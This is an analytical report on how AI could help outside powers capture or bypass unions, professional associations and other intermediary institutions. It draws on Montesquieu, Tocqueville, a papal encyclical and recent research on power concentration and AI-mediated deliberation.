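# Capture of intermediary institutions as a pathway to AI-enabled power concentration

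## What intermediary institutions are and how they can be captured

Intermediary institutions are organized bodies that stand between the individual and the state, such as trade unions, professional associations, churches, charities and sports clubs. They can make collective decisions and act on them, unlike a crowd or a customer base. Political theorists have counted them among the checks on rulers since the eighteenth century, and regimes that wanted total power, including Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union, worked to take them over. Researchers who study the governance of artificial intelligence (AI) now worry that the technology could help a few people gain lasting control over everyone else. Capturing intermediary institutions is one way that might happen.

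### What these bodies do

A bus drivers' union, a national medical association and a small-town amateur choir are all intermediary institutions. The union negotiates a wage agreement that no driver could get alone. The medical association sets standards: it writes a code of conduct, runs examinations, and in some countries has a say in who may practice. All three provide services, such as a lawyer for a dismissed driver, a training course for a surgeon, or a conductor and company for a singer. They also keep their members informed, because people who meet regularly tell one another things that an employer or a ministry would not.

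Intermediary institutions can also organize refusal. The power of refusal is people's ability to stop an action by declining to do work that a ruler needs for it. Drivers can strike, and doctors can agree that no member of their association will assist at an execution. A choir can decline to sing at a rally, but this will trouble a ruler much less than a strike that stops the buses, because the rally can go ahead without the choir. A driver who refuses alone will be replaced, but a union lets each driver know that the others will refuse too, and it may pay them while they do.

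An association can lose some of these functions and keep others. A union can go on running holiday homes after it has lost the ability to strike, which is roughly what happened in the Soviet Union. So the fact that an association still has its name, building and members is weak evidence that it can still check anyone's power.

### Montesquieu's channels and Tocqueville's associations

The classic argument for intermediate powers comes from Charles-Louis de Secondat, Baron de Montesquieu, in *The Spirit of the Laws* (1748). Montesquieu held office in one such power, the parlement of Bordeaux, a regional high court. He inherited the post of deputy president, according to Touro's *Charles Louis de Secondat, Baron de Montesquieu (1689-1755)*, a textbook chapter with extracts from the book.

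Montesquieu's argument depends on the difference between a monarchy and a despotism. One person rules in both, but a monarch rules by fundamental laws. Those laws presuppose "intermediate channels" through which the monarch's power flows. The most important is the nobility, followed by the clergy, the cities with their privileges, and the courts that keep the laws. If everything depends on one person's passing will, nothing is fixed, and so there is no fundamental law. Montesquieu warned that abolishing the privileges of lords, clergy and cities would turn a monarchy into either a popular state or a despotism.

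Montesquieu thought intermediate powers could be useful without being admirable. He called the nobility ignorant and indolent, and he thought a powerful clergy dangerous in a republic. Yet he valued the church in Spain and Portugal, where the old laws had fallen, as the only remaining barrier against arbitrary power. His argument therefore applies even to a corrupt union or a self-serving medical association, as long as it can still obstruct someone's use of power.

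Montesquieu's intermediary powers both restrain a ruler and transmit the ruler's orders. A ruler who abolishes one of these bodies removes the restraint but also loses a way to transmit orders. Capturing the body instead removes the restraint and lets the ruler send orders through it to people who are used to listening to it.

The French Revolution swept most of this layer away. Cosmos Institute's *Greatness and the Machine*, an essay on AI and self-government, contrasts Montesquieu, who wanted to divide power, with Alexis de Tocqueville, who came a century later and wanted to spread it. In the second volume of *Democracy in America* (1840), Tocqueville asked what could replace the nobles' role in a society of equals. He reasoned that a few rich people in an aristocracy can achieve things alone because each commands many dependents. Citizens of a democracy are independent and individually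 weak, and none can oblige the others to help, so they can do hardly anything unless they learn to combine voluntarily.

Tocqueville's best example is organized refusal. When he first heard that 100,000 Americans had publicly pledged to give up spirits, he took it for a joke and wondered why they could not drink water at home. He came to see that the pledge had to be public because that made private habits visible to the whole country. In France, he guessed, each of them would have separately petitioned the government to watch the taverns.

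Tocqueville argued that associations of this kind could take the place of the old aristocracy without its injustice. Even a trading company or a scientific society "cannot be disposed of at pleasure, or oppressed without remonstrance," and when it defends its own rights against the government, it protects everybody's. But he also saw a weakness in democratic associations. They need many members, who live far apart and must act together without meeting. In his day they needed a newspaper to do this, which means an association may depend on a channel that someone else owns.

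Many of Tocqueville's French contemporaries thought the government should do more to make up for the weakness of citizens. Tocqueville thought that the more the state stood in for associations, the more people would lose the habit of combining, and the more they would then need the state. He pictured this ending in an "immense and tutelary power," mild and attentive, that looks after people's security and pleasures, manages their main concerns and keeps them in permanent childhood. He thought elections would not solve this, because people would leave their dependence just long enough to choose a master and then go back to it.

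Tocqueville's forecast has a mixed record. He expected rulers to be guardians rather than tyrants, and thought violent episodes would be rare and brief. Germany and Russia got tyrants, who suppressed associations that people still belonged to. His evidence that free association and political liberty go together was also thin. He observed that civil associations are rare in countries that prohibit political ones, but a third factor could cause both. He argued more persuasively that when a government bans some associations and permits others, people avoid all of them because they cannot tell in advance which are safe.

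Tocqueville wrote that no earlier sovereign had tried to run a great empire without the help of intermediate powers, and that anyone who had tried would have failed because of "want of information," a lack of administrative machinery, and the inequality of ranks. Inequality of ranks is a social fact, but a shortage of information and clerks is the kind of obstacle that a technology such as AI can remove.

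### Subsidiarity and the encyclical on AI

Catholic social teaching turns a similar intuition into a rule, the principle of subsidiarity. Under this principle, higher authorities should not take over the role of individuals, families, local communities and intermediary organizations, and should actively protect their freedom to act. The state may step in when it must, but it should not permanently displace the bodies it helps.

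The church has mostly applied subsidiarity to governments. *Magnifica Humanitas* (Leo XIV, 2026), an encyclical (a formal papal letter of teaching) on AI dated 15 May 2026, applies it to large technology companies. In the digital world, Leo XIV writes, the highest level is "not the State, but rather major economic and technological actors." These companies hold the expertise and the data, and they set the terms on which others gain access or become visible. Many have more resources than governments do. Subsidiarity therefore requires them not to impose their decisions from above. The safeguards Leo XIV names include independent checks, transparency about algorithms, fair access to data, and a way to appeal. He also calls on states to make rules that give associations, universities and religious institutions a voice.

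Later in the Vatican text, he writes that communities and intermediary organizations must not become "passive recipients of decisions made elsewhere." They need to be able to make choices and corrections themselves, not just oversee a system after someone else has fixed the standards. He credits the unions, cooperatives and welfare organizations that grew out of earlier Catholic teaching with doing a great deal for workers, but says that they no longer suffice by themselves and that unions have to open up to new kinds of employment.

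Tapia and Welikala, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Common Good*, read the encyclical as constitutional scholars and argue that its deeper significance lies in treating AI as a change in the structure of power. That seems right, though the encyclical sets out a norm and does not try to show that any association has lost its independence to an AI company. The church is also an intermediary institution, with its own stake in the rule. These passages warn that others will make decisions without associations, which is closer to Tocqueville's fear than to a hostile takeover. Leo XIV also widens the range of possible captors, because if he is right about where the highest level now sits, a captor need not be a government.

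### What counts as capture

In this report, an institution is captured when an outside power gains lasting control over its decisions, even if its name and members stay the same. A useful test is whether the institution could still make and carry out a decision against that power on an issue the power cares about.

Lobbying does not meet this test for capture. A drug company that presses a medical association to endorse a treatment may get its way, but the association can turn it down next year. Ordinary influence does not meet the test either. A bishop whom a union's members admire, or a donor whose opinion a choir respects, can affect a decision without controlling it. Cases involving money are harder to judge. *Alexis de Tocqueville and the Art of Association* (2025), a Vital City essay on American nonprofits, cites an Urban Institute survey in which 68 percent of nonprofits received government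 grants or contracts in 2022, and 29 percent of nonprofit revenue came from government agencies. It concludes that Tocqueville would have seen the most dependent nonprofits as appendages of the government. This is plausible for groups that live almost wholly on public contracts. But 71 percent of the sector's revenue came from other sources, and dependence becomes capture only when the funder can use it to decide what the institution does.

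Intermediary institutions can also decline, and even die, without anyone gaining control of them. Vital City reports that nearly two-thirds of American households gave to charity in 2008 and fewer than half did in 2018. It also draws on the political scientist Theda Skocpol, who traced how advocacy groups with professional staff, whose members are mostly names on a mailing list, began replacing volunteer-run national federations in the 1960s.

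An outside power that wants a body out of its way has five main methods:

1. Seize it: occupy the offices, take the funds, and dissolve or absorb the organization.
2. Replace its leaders: leave the body standing and install officers who answer to someone else.
3. Found a rival with a legal monopoly: give a new organization the sole right to bargain, license or represent.
4. Control its money or license: make its income or its permission to operate depend on good behavior.
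5. Supply its members so well that they leave: offer what people joined for, until they no longer need to belong.

Replacing the leaders and controlling the money are capture in the strict sense. Seizing an organization can capture or destroy it, depending on what the new owner does with it. A monopoly rival or a better supplier neutralizes a body without capturing it. The old union may still vote as it likes, but its vote no longer influences anyone. In practice rulers combine these methods, and the Nazi term *Gleichschaltung*, or coordination, covered several of them.

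Supplying members directly with what their institution used to provide differs from the other methods of capture because it needs no force and possibly no intention. It is Tocqueville's gentle state at the scale of a single club. From inside the club it looks just like ordinary decline, but it differs in where the members go. If a choir folds because its singers would rather watch television, the town has only lost a choir. But if drivers stop paying union dues because one company's system now gives them legal advice, news of their trade and help with their employer, that company gains influence the union used to have, and the drivers have no vote in how the company uses it.

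### From captured associations to concentrated power

Power concentration means that a small group gains durable control over decisions that many people or bodies used to share. It is AI-enabled when AI does a substantial part of the work. In *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, Stead and Hobbs give a stricter definition for the worst cases. Following the sociologist Max Weber, they define power as an actor's ability to secure the outcomes it favors, even when others resist. In their definition, concentration is extreme when AI enables one actor or a small group to acquire power, they use it to severely disempower a majority of people, and the result becomes so entrenched that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. Associations matter most to the last condition, because contesting a decision usually takes organization. A takeover of one union, or of every union in one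 country, would fall well short of the extreme threshold, but it could remove some of the people who would have resisted.

AI could affect intermediary institutions in two ways. The first is mediation, in which an association's members, officers and outside partners come to deal with one another through an AI system, much as the scattered members of Tocqueville's associations did through a newspaper. Whoever controls the system might then influence what the association learns and decides. The second is substitution, in which an AI system provides what people used to get from an association or a profession, so that they no longer need that institution.

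Twentieth-century regimes captured associations partly because they needed unions to reach workers and doctors to treat the sick, and feared what either might do if left alone. AI might make this kind of capture easier, or unnecessary if a ruler with enough machines no longer needs the people these associations organize. It might also strengthen the associations by giving a small union the kind of research and legal help that only a ministry could once afford.

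## The case that AI makes capture easier

A few people can seize a government, but running one takes many. Ten soldiers carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana, according to *Extreme power concentration*, an overview by the researcher Rose Hadshar for the careers-advice organization 80,000 Hours. The Manhattan Project, by contrast, employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon needs about 1.5 million. Leaders of undertakings that large have to convince the people in them that the work is good, or at least tolerable. Those who expect AI to make capture easier think it could remove this need, and unions and professional bodies would then lose much of their influence over rulers.

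### Rulers and the people they need

*Request for proposals on extreme power concentration*, published in 2026 by the grantmaker Longview Philanthropy, states this argument most directly. Longview calls the mechanism "coalition substitution and institutional capture." In the past, anyone who wanted to centralize power needed the cooperation of employees, soldiers, bureaucrats, judges and intelligence officers, and any of them could object. If AI takes over most of these roles, much of that protection disappears. Longview adds that human bureaucracies are slow and imperfect, which also limits what a government can do. A government that has AI agents carry out its work may face neither limit.

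*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) applies the same reasoning to dictators. Even dictators have needed a coalition of supporters to administer the state and prevent uprisings, which has given those supporters some influence. They would lose that influence if AI that obeys the dictator could perform the state's key functions.

The historical half of the argument relies on actual refusals. In 1983 Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer, chose not to tell his superiors when the early-warning system falsely reported missiles launched from the United States. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that the world avoided nuclear war because humans kept enough control over these weapons, and asks whether military AI can leave room for the same kind of disobedience. Petrov acted alone, however, and happened to be on duty. Refusals that require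 many people, such as strikes, usually need the backing of an association.

Coalition substitution would make associations easier to take over. A ruler who seizes a medical association today risks a strike by its members, and needs loyal people to answer its letters, discipline its members and license new doctors. AI that could treat patients and handle the paperwork would reduce both problems. This extends Longview's argument, since its list of roles does not include union officers or the leaders of professional bodies. Longview also acknowledges that it lacks detailed forecasts of how power concentration could unfold, though it thinks some hard-to-reverse steps could plausibly happen within five years.

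### States that stop depending on citizens

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) extends the argument from a ruler's staff to the whole population. It describes how people influence governments and markets deliberately, by voting, striking or boycotting companies. People also have influence because states and economies cannot function without human work, and so have to keep them reasonably healthy, educated and willing to work. Kulveit and colleagues think this second kind of influence matters more, and that it is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

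A state depends on its citizens for taxes, which gives it a reason to look after their productivity. It depends on soldiers and police, who may refuse an order or stand aside while someone else overthrows the government. It also depends on officials and judges, who use discretion in applying its laws. AI could reduce all three kinds of dependence. If AI companies paid most of the taxes and AI systems did most of the policing and casework, a government could neglect or mistreat its citizens with much less harm to itself.

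The best available evidence for this comes from rentier states that rely on oil revenue, many of which are less answerable to their citizens than states that rely on taxes. Norway is the obvious exception. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar says oil provides roughly 30 percent of state revenue in Norway, 70 percent in the Gulf states and 90 percent in Equatorial Guinea. Norway may have stayed democratic because its institutions were already strong when the oil money arrived, which would give other established democracies grounds for hope. Another possible explanation is that oil never paid for most of the state. In that case Norway's example offers other democracies little reassurance, because Hadshar expects nearly all revenue to come from AI eventually.

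Kulveit and colleagues think this could happen without anyone planning it. They expect governments to adopt AI because rival states do, and because it is cheaper than human staff and easier to control. AI officials, "if successfully controlled, do not form independent power bases" or challenge authority out of personal conviction. Montesquieu valued nobles and clergy for having power bases of their own. A state could lose such independent power bases through a long series of sensible AI purchases, while elections and oversight boards continued as before.

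Kulveit and colleagues argue that the obvious remedy, having the state tax AI and share the proceeds, would keep people fed but make them more dependent, because the state would then have economic leverage over citizens who have none over it. Tocqueville had a similar fear about a government that looked after everyone.

All of this is a forecast. Most governments still rely heavily on taxes from their citizens. The oil comparison shows that a state can become less responsive when its money comes from elsewhere, but it does not show that AI will produce that money.

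### An illustration: when doctors refuse

A simple calculation shows how AI could change the odds of a refusal. The example is an illustration, and its numbers are invented. Suppose a country's doctors stop work to protest against a ruler, and count the normal level of medical service as 1. The ruler needs a share *q* of that service to avoid a crisis. A share *r* of the doctors refuse to work, and an obedient AI system can supply a share *a* of normal service without them. The service that remains is then 1 − *r* + *a*. The refusal works only if this is less than *q*, which means that

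*r* > 1 − *q* + *a*.

Suppose the ruler needs 60 percent of normal service (*q* = 0.6). Without AI, a refusal works if more than 40 percent of doctors join. If AI can supply 30 percent of normal service, more than 70 percent have to join. If AI can supply 60 percent, the refusal fails even if every doctor joins.

The formula assumes that all doctors contribute equally. In reality, a hospital that loses its few anesthetists cannot operate, however many other doctors turn up. It also assumes that the AI works without doctors. Suppose instead that AI only makes each doctor who stays at work more productive, by the same fraction *a*. The remaining service is then (1 − *r*)(1 + *a*), and the numbers look much better for the doctors:

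| AI's contribution (*a*) | Doctors who must refuse if AI works without them | Doctors who must refuse if AI only helps those still working |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | over 40% | over 40% |
| 0.3 | over 70% | over 54% |
| 0.6 | no refusal is enough | over 62.5% |

Coalition substitution depends on AI replacing all or most of the people involved. If AI only assists them, refusing to cooperate is harder but still has some effect.

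The most important assumption is that the AI obeys the ruler. A model might refuse, perhaps because its developer trained it to. Longview wants to fund work on AI that follows the law, including whether it should refuse orders a court would probably reject. The company that runs the model could also withdraw it. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026), a study of threats to civilian control, starts from the observation that rulers both need and fear their armies. It notes that AI gives the state more capacity but makes its leaders dependent on whoever provides the AI. In the example, a ruler who relies on a foreign company's medical AI has moved some of the power to refuse from the doctors to that company.

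*r* also depends on *a*. Doctors who risk their jobs by refusing want to know that enough others will join them, so fewer will refuse if the share needed rises from 40 to 70 percent. Their association would normally reassure them, but if the ruler has captured it, the number who refuse may fall just as AI raises the number needed.

AI changes this calculation little when a ruler needs only a few doctors. A handful of willing physicians is enough to attend executions, for example, so *q* is close to zero and a boycott would have to be almost unanimous even without AI.

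### Many decisions become one

AI could also change who decides whether to carry out an order. If a ruler orders doctors in an ordinary health service to report every patient injured at a protest, thousands of doctors each decide whether to comply. Some will forget or record a false cause, such as a fall, and one may call a journalist. But if a single AI system writes the patient records, whoever controls it makes that decision once for every clinic.

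Even small chances of dissent add up when many people have to cooperate. If 1,000 doctors each had an independent 1 percent chance of exposing a secret order, the chance that all of them stayed silent would be about 1 in 23,000 (0.99^1000). If one person controlled the system and had the same 1 percent chance of exposing the order, it would stay secret 99 times out of 100. Real doctors' decisions are not independent, since they watch one another and fear the same police, so the true gap would be smaller.

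Something close to this happened in Australia's Robodebt scheme, in which an automated system sent welfare recipients demands for money and left them to prove that they did not owe it. *The Chancellor Trap* (2026), a paper on AI in government administration, argues that the system shielded ministers from the harm they were doing, and that the policy continued long after complaints would have overwhelmed a human bureaucracy. Robodebt used far simpler software than today's AI, which suggests that centralizing decisions does not require a major technical advance. However, the comparison with a human bureaucracy cannot be tested, and human clerks have enforced many cruel rules. The scale of the injustice eventually led to a Royal Commission, a formal public inquiry.

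The person who makes the single decision may not be the ruler. *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems* (Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, working draft, March 2026) lists seven risks. One is that when governments buy advanced AI, authority over values passes from elected officials to the model's developers, who build their own rules into it. A medical association that used such a model to advise members on ethics would face the same problem. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues say that all seven risks are already visible to some degree, and they open with AI-generated robocalls that reached an estimated 25,000 New Hampshire voters in January 2024. The calls are good evidence that deception has become cheap, but they are not evidence about whether citizens are losing leverage, another of the seven risks.

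### Concentration without a coup

Hadshar is mainly concerned that power could become concentrated without military force. In the future she describes to 80,000 Hours, the United States still holds elections, but small groups inside the parties choose the candidates. These groups increasingly rely on AI systems that favor the interests of the large technology companies that run them. The candidates they choose approve of what the companies are doing. Voters no longer have jobs, so they choose whoever offers the best state benefits, and they are content because they are getting richer. Meanwhile, a few people decide foreign policy and investment among themselves.

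A political party is an intermediary institution, so this scenario includes a case of capture. The party keeps its name, members and nominating committee, but the company that runs the AI captures it through mediation, by shaping what the committee sees. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* describes a similar arrangement in government, in which officials still sign decisions but machine-run infrastructure determines which policies are feasible. Nobody has documented AI capturing a party or a ministry in this way.

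Hadshar expects three forces to combine. Some groups may use AI to seize control of institutions outright, some may become rich enough to bypass them, and most people may lose track of what is happening. People could no longer strike once they had no jobs. She regards labor as an unusually safe source of power, unlike savings or a state benefit, because others can imprison a worker but cannot take the ability to work and use it themselves.

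Hadshar's interviewer objects that almost nobody wants this outcome, including most of today's rich and powerful, and asks why they would not stop it. Hadshar answers that events may move too fast, and that people may be confused, distracted or bought off. She also expects journalists and judges to depend on AI because they could not otherwise keep up with the volume of information. Her answer is weaker where associations work well. A union that meets regularly and pays someone to watch employers and ministers exists partly to notice such changes and organize a response, so AI would have to confuse associations as well as the public for Hadshar's scenario to happen.

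She acknowledges that much of her case depends on future progress. If AI stayed at its level at the time of the interview, she says, she would worry about moderate concentration of power but not much about extreme concentration. She also accepts that manual work may become more valuable before it becomes less so, because it is harder to automate. Bus drivers could then gain bargaining power while office workers lost theirs, and might use that period to win lasting protections.

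### Erosion that nobody intends

Separately, the legal scholars Hartzog and Silbey (2025) argue in *How AI Destroys Institutions* that AI weakens institutions when it is used as designed. Their argument does not depend on a ruler or an ambitious company. Hendrix (2026), introducing an interview with them in *Considering How AI Destroys Democratic Institutions*, stresses that in most cases they see the AI as working exactly as intended.

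Hartzog and Silbey use "institution" to mean the shared norms of a field such as medicine or law, and "organization" to mean a particular hospital or court. But the damage they describe happens inside organizations, so it could also happen inside a union or a medical association.

Their first concern is the loss of expertise. When an experienced employee trains a successor, the organization keeps its knowledge and adapts it to new conditions. If AI does the work instead, the handover never happens and people's skills fade. AI's mistakes also do harm, because someone has to find and repair them. They cite reports that Elsa, an AI system at the US Food and Drug Administration, invented studies. They also claim that AI can rarely produce original ideas, which is less plausible now than when they wrote it. The point about skills does not depend on that claim, since people may stop practicing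 sooner if the AI is good.

Hartzog and Silbey also worry about AI making decisions. An organization's rules stay legitimate partly because people can see them, argue about them and sometimes refuse to apply them. When an insurer uses AI to decide which medical bills to pay, the patient may learn only that the cost has gone up. The system's designers now make the moral choice, and the clerk who might have questioned it is gone. Hartzog and Silbey use the example of Petrov to argue that an organization that replaces people with AI loses a source of moral courage, because AI has nothing at stake and no reason to challenge a superior.

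Finally, Hartzog and Silbey think AI separates people. Members who ask a chatbot instead of a colleague have fewer chances to build trust or learn to disagree. They cite a survey about "workslop," AI-written material that creates more work for whoever receives it. Half the recipients thought less of the sender's ability afterward, and 42 percent found the sender less trustworthy. This is direct evidence that careless use of AI can sour relations between colleagues, but not that whole organizations decline as a result. Losing that trust could be serious for a union, because drivers are more likely to join a strike when they know and trust the people asking.

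These three kinds of damage can happen without an outsider gaining control, so they are not capture, but they could make capture easier by leaving an association with fewer people who know how it works, object to bad decisions or trust one another enough to resist. Hartzog and Silbey go much further, calling current AI systems "a death sentence for civic institutions," but their evidence does not support that certainty. They offer the US Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) as a textbook case because it used AI to monitor federal employees and combine data that agencies had deliberately kept apart. Political leaders chose to do those things, so DOGE is better evidence of what people can do deliberately with AI than of unintended harm. Other scholars have also disputed the paper, including Andrew Perlman, whose response the legal review site Jotwell considers alongside it.

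### What this literature says about associations

Few of these writers study unions, professional bodies or clubs directly. Longview and *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* concentrate on the state and on AI companies. Kulveit and colleagues say only, in part of one sentence, that workers and their unions could lose leverage once employers have AI alternatives. Hartzog and Silbey discuss courts, universities, the press and civic life, but mention religious and civic organizations only briefly. Their closest example is the California bar, which used AI to help write bar exam questions.

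An exception is Georgetown Security Studies Review's *Democracy Dies in Data Centers*, an opinion essay whose argument centers on associations. It draws on the political scientist Eva Bellin's comparison of Tunisia and Egypt during the Arab Spring. Tunisia's General Labour Union was large and independent, and it pressed the new government to become democratic. Egypt's rulers had spent years repressing and co-opting such groups, so few were able or willing to do the same. The essay predicts that AI will cripple unions and shrink the middle class by replacing office workers first, and that people will spend time with chatbots that they might have spent with one another.

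The comparison supports the claim that an independent union can affect whether a country becomes democratic. It cannot show how much AI would help a ruler capture a union, because Egypt's rulers did so without AI.

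## The case that AI strengthens associations or improves on them

Like rulers, a union with a single paid officer could use AI to do work that once took a large staff. Some writers therefore expect associations to grow stronger as organizing becomes cheaper. Others argue that some intermediary institutions, especially the professions, charge high prices and leave many people without help, so the public would gain if AI took over part of their work. The two claims can conflict, because a cheap AI lawyer that helps a drivers' union also takes business from the members of a bar association.

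### What a small union could afford

A bus drivers' union might have 400 members who speak six languages, and one paid officer. If the employer proposed a new shift pattern, the officer would like to see what drivers in other cities agreed to, check the proposal against labor law, translate it, and ask every member what they would accept. Without AI, she would only have time to phone the dozen members she knows best. With AI, she could have the comparison, the translations and a draft legal objection within a day, though she would still want a lawyer to read the draft.

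Consulting all 400 is harder, because someone has to turn 400 answers into a position that most members will support. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) follows the political scientist James Fishkin in describing this kind of problem as a trilemma. A group wants everyone to take part, count equally and think carefully, but it usually has to give up one of these. A ballot reaches every driver and counts them equally, but nobody has to think hard before ticking a box. A weekend meeting of 20 drivers allows careful thought but leaves out the other 380.

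### How an AI mediator finds common ground

The best-known attempt to escape the trilemma is the Habermas Machine, which Google DeepMind built and named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tried it on small groups of British adults, who discussed questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. It works in six steps:

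1. Each person privately writes a short opinion, with reasons.
2. A language model drafts many statements that try to express what the group has in common.
3. A second model uses each person's opinion to predict how that person would rank the drafts.
4. The system combines the predicted rankings, as in an election, and shows the group the drafts that did best.
5. The members rank these drafts themselves and privately criticize the winner.
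6. The system writes new drafts that take account of the criticisms, and the members vote again.

The simulated election in steps 3 and 4 contributes more to the result than the drafting does. In an invented example, five drivers consider three draft statements about new shifts: A rejects the shifts, B accepts them for a trial year, and C accepts them in return for more pay. Two drivers rank the drafts A, B, C, two rank them C, B, A, and one ranks them B, A, C. B has the fewest first choices. But the Schulze method, one way of combining rankings, compares the drafts in pairs, and B beats both A and C by three votes to two. The system returns B, the only draft that no driver ranks last.

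If the model wrongly predicts that the fifth driver prefers A to B, A wins both of its contests and the system returns A. The drivers can still criticize A or vote it down, but they may never see B.

To compare the AI with human mediators, Tessler and colleagues formed 75 groups of six and randomly made one member of each group the mediator. The mediators were trained and promised a generous bonus for each statement the group preferred. Participants preferred the AI's statement to the human's 56 percent of the time. The AI's statements were longer, but participants still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length. In further groups, participants preferred statements revised after criticism to the originals about two-thirds of the time. They also ended up less divided, which did not happen when people simply exchanged opinions. The AI's advantage was modest, and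 the human mediators were ordinary participants, who may have been much worse at the job than an experienced union negotiator.

### What later trials found

Members may not want an AI mediator. In *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation* (2025), Jungherr and Rauchfleisch showed 1,850 people in Germany descriptions of tasks such as summarizing arguments or checking facts, and randomly attributed each task to a human or an AI. People were less interested in taking part when the task was attributed to AI, and they expected lower quality. Those who already saw AI as risky were especially reluctant. A union that used AI to consult its members might hear too little from those who distrust AI most.

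Most participants preferred having an AI facilitator in the larger of two studies reported in *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026). Groups of three divided real donations among charities after a five-minute written discussion. Each of the 675 participants went through one round without a facilitator and two with different AI facilitators. The AI did not significantly increase agreement, which was already high without it. Many participants said it made sure everyone was heard, but the split of turns between members stayed about as unequal as without it, and people took slightly fewer turns.

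The AI facilitators also changed how groups divided the money. Groups with AI gave the Global Fund for Women 3.8 or 5.5 percentage points less than groups without it, depending on the facilitator's instructions. Transcripts suggest that this happened because the AI kept restating the splits that members proposed, including unusual ones, which made the unusual ones look more legitimate. Parisi and colleagues treat this finding as exploratory because they had not designed the studies to look for it. They could see the shift only by comparing hundreds of discussions, which a union that holds one discussion could not do.

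Participants' trust is therefore a poor guide to whether a mediator is neutral. According to MINT Research's *Letter in Science (2025)*, the philosophers Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg raised a similar worry about the Habermas Machine, suggesting that people may trust such a system because they misunderstand the choices behind it, such as how it ranks statements. Associations could work together on some of the checks for neutrality. Jensen and Reynolds, in *Why Tocqueville Would Embrace AI Benchmarking*, propose that civil society groups help test the AI agents that governments use in important decisions. Unions could test their own mediators in the same way.

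AI may help groups more before a discussion than during it. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,173 Americans to one of three seven-minute tasks. Some talked to a chatbot that asked what they knew, what they were assuming and how an opponent might reason. Others answered similar questions in writing, and the rest watched an unrelated video. All participants then discussed a policy in groups of three. The chatbot groups scored 0.31 standard deviations higher than the video groups on an index of discussion quality, which measures giving reasons, respecting counterarguments and trying to agree. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average chatbot group did better than about 62 percent of the video groups. The benefit was clearest where members disagreed. These results call for some caution because the same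 language model ran the chatbot and graded the discussions, although Li and colleagues checked its grades against another model's and against human judgments of 108 messages.

Even so, members have to put in time and effort. As *Habermolt* (2026) points out, an AI mediator can combine thousands of opinions, but people still have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops. *Understanding what citizens think about Antimicrobial Resistance* describes a deliberation in six middle-income countries, in which an AI-assisted platform managed the speaking queue and prompted quiet members of each video group. Organizers didn't have to find a moderator for every group of eight to ten people, but each participant still spent about ten hours.

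A more basic limit is that these experiments brought strangers together to talk but did not ask them to do anything risky afterward. *AI and Democratic Publics* (Farrell and Han, 2025) criticizes research on improving democracy with AI for making strong and often unstated assumptions about how democracy works. Here the assumption seems to be that groups mainly lack agreement. Drivers may all agree that the new shifts are bad and still not strike, because each doubts that the others will. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) cites critics who say that optimizing for agreement can turn deliberation into a product. For a union, the process itself is useful because drivers who argue in the same room find out who is angry enough to act.

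### Agents that act for members

AI agents, which can carry out long series of actions toward a goal, could do more of the work of organizing. *AI Agents and Democratic Resilience* (Lazar and Cuéllar 2025) describes three ways agents might serve citizens. As a cognitive prosthetic, an agent could help people find information and act on their considered goals. As a shield, it could detect manipulation or hide someone's digital traces from a company. As an advocate, it could assert a person's rights, for instance against someone who uses lawsuits to silence critics.

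Lazar and Cuéllar expect advocates to be most effective when groups use them. In the full essay, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they imagine civil society organizations using agents to represent a community when they lack the staff to do so. The agents could consult millions of members, test messages and form coalitions with the agents of individual people. Lazar and Cuéllar borrow Oscar Wilde's complaint that socialism takes too many evenings, and suggest that agents could do some of the work that fills them. An agent could also do the job of the newspaper that Tocqueville's associations relied on, and could reply to members who write in.

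They also argue for limits, with people setting the agenda, forming a common will and making the final decision themselves, partly because citizens who lose a vote can accept the result only if they can see how it came about. They add that taking part in person can signal commitment because it requires a sacrifice. This is a serious problem for organizing that takes little effort. An employer who sees 400 drivers give up a Saturday to march learns that they might also give up a week's wages, but learns very little from 400 letters that an agent wrote in a minute.

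### Bargaining over information

Journalists, researchers and artists might bargain collectively with AI companies, as bus drivers do with a bus company. *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (Vincent, Prewitt and Li, 2025) starts from an old problem in economics: information is expensive to produce but costs almost nothing to copy, so competition pushes its price toward zero. Most of the value then goes to whoever can collect and process information on a large scale. AI makes collecting and processing it much easier, and Vincent and colleagues fear that this will concentrate wealth in a few companies and leave other people little reason to produce new information.

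Vincent and colleagues propose a new kind of intermediary institution. Journalists, for example, would give an organization they trust the right to license their work, and it would negotiate with AI companies over pay, permitted uses and reporting. Religious and local communities could do the same with the information they generate. Competition law is an obstacle because it often treats sellers who agree on terms as a cartel, so Vincent and colleagues want governments to create safe harbors that exempt such groups. They doubt that regulation alone would work, given the political influence of AI companies. They also doubt that freely available models would solve the problem, since profiting from those models still takes capital.

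The proposal depends on members being able to withhold their work, so it has the same weaknesses as a strike. A newspaper guild can withhold future articles but not those that an AI company has already copied. Writers outside the guild may sell their articles to the company, and the company may manage without articles from either group. The guild would be strongest where its members produce something new that the company cannot get elsewhere, such as local court reporting. The guild could also become a target for capture, since one organization would control what thousands of people had controlled separately.

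### Who gains more from cheap organizing

Employers and governments can buy the same AI as unions. Suppose the drivers' union has the equivalent of one researcher and the bus company has fifty. If AI gives each side twenty more at almost no cost, the union's research capacity rises from 2 percent of the company's to 30 percent (21 against 70). If AI instead makes each side's existing resources twenty times as productive, the union stays at 2 percent (20 against 1,000).

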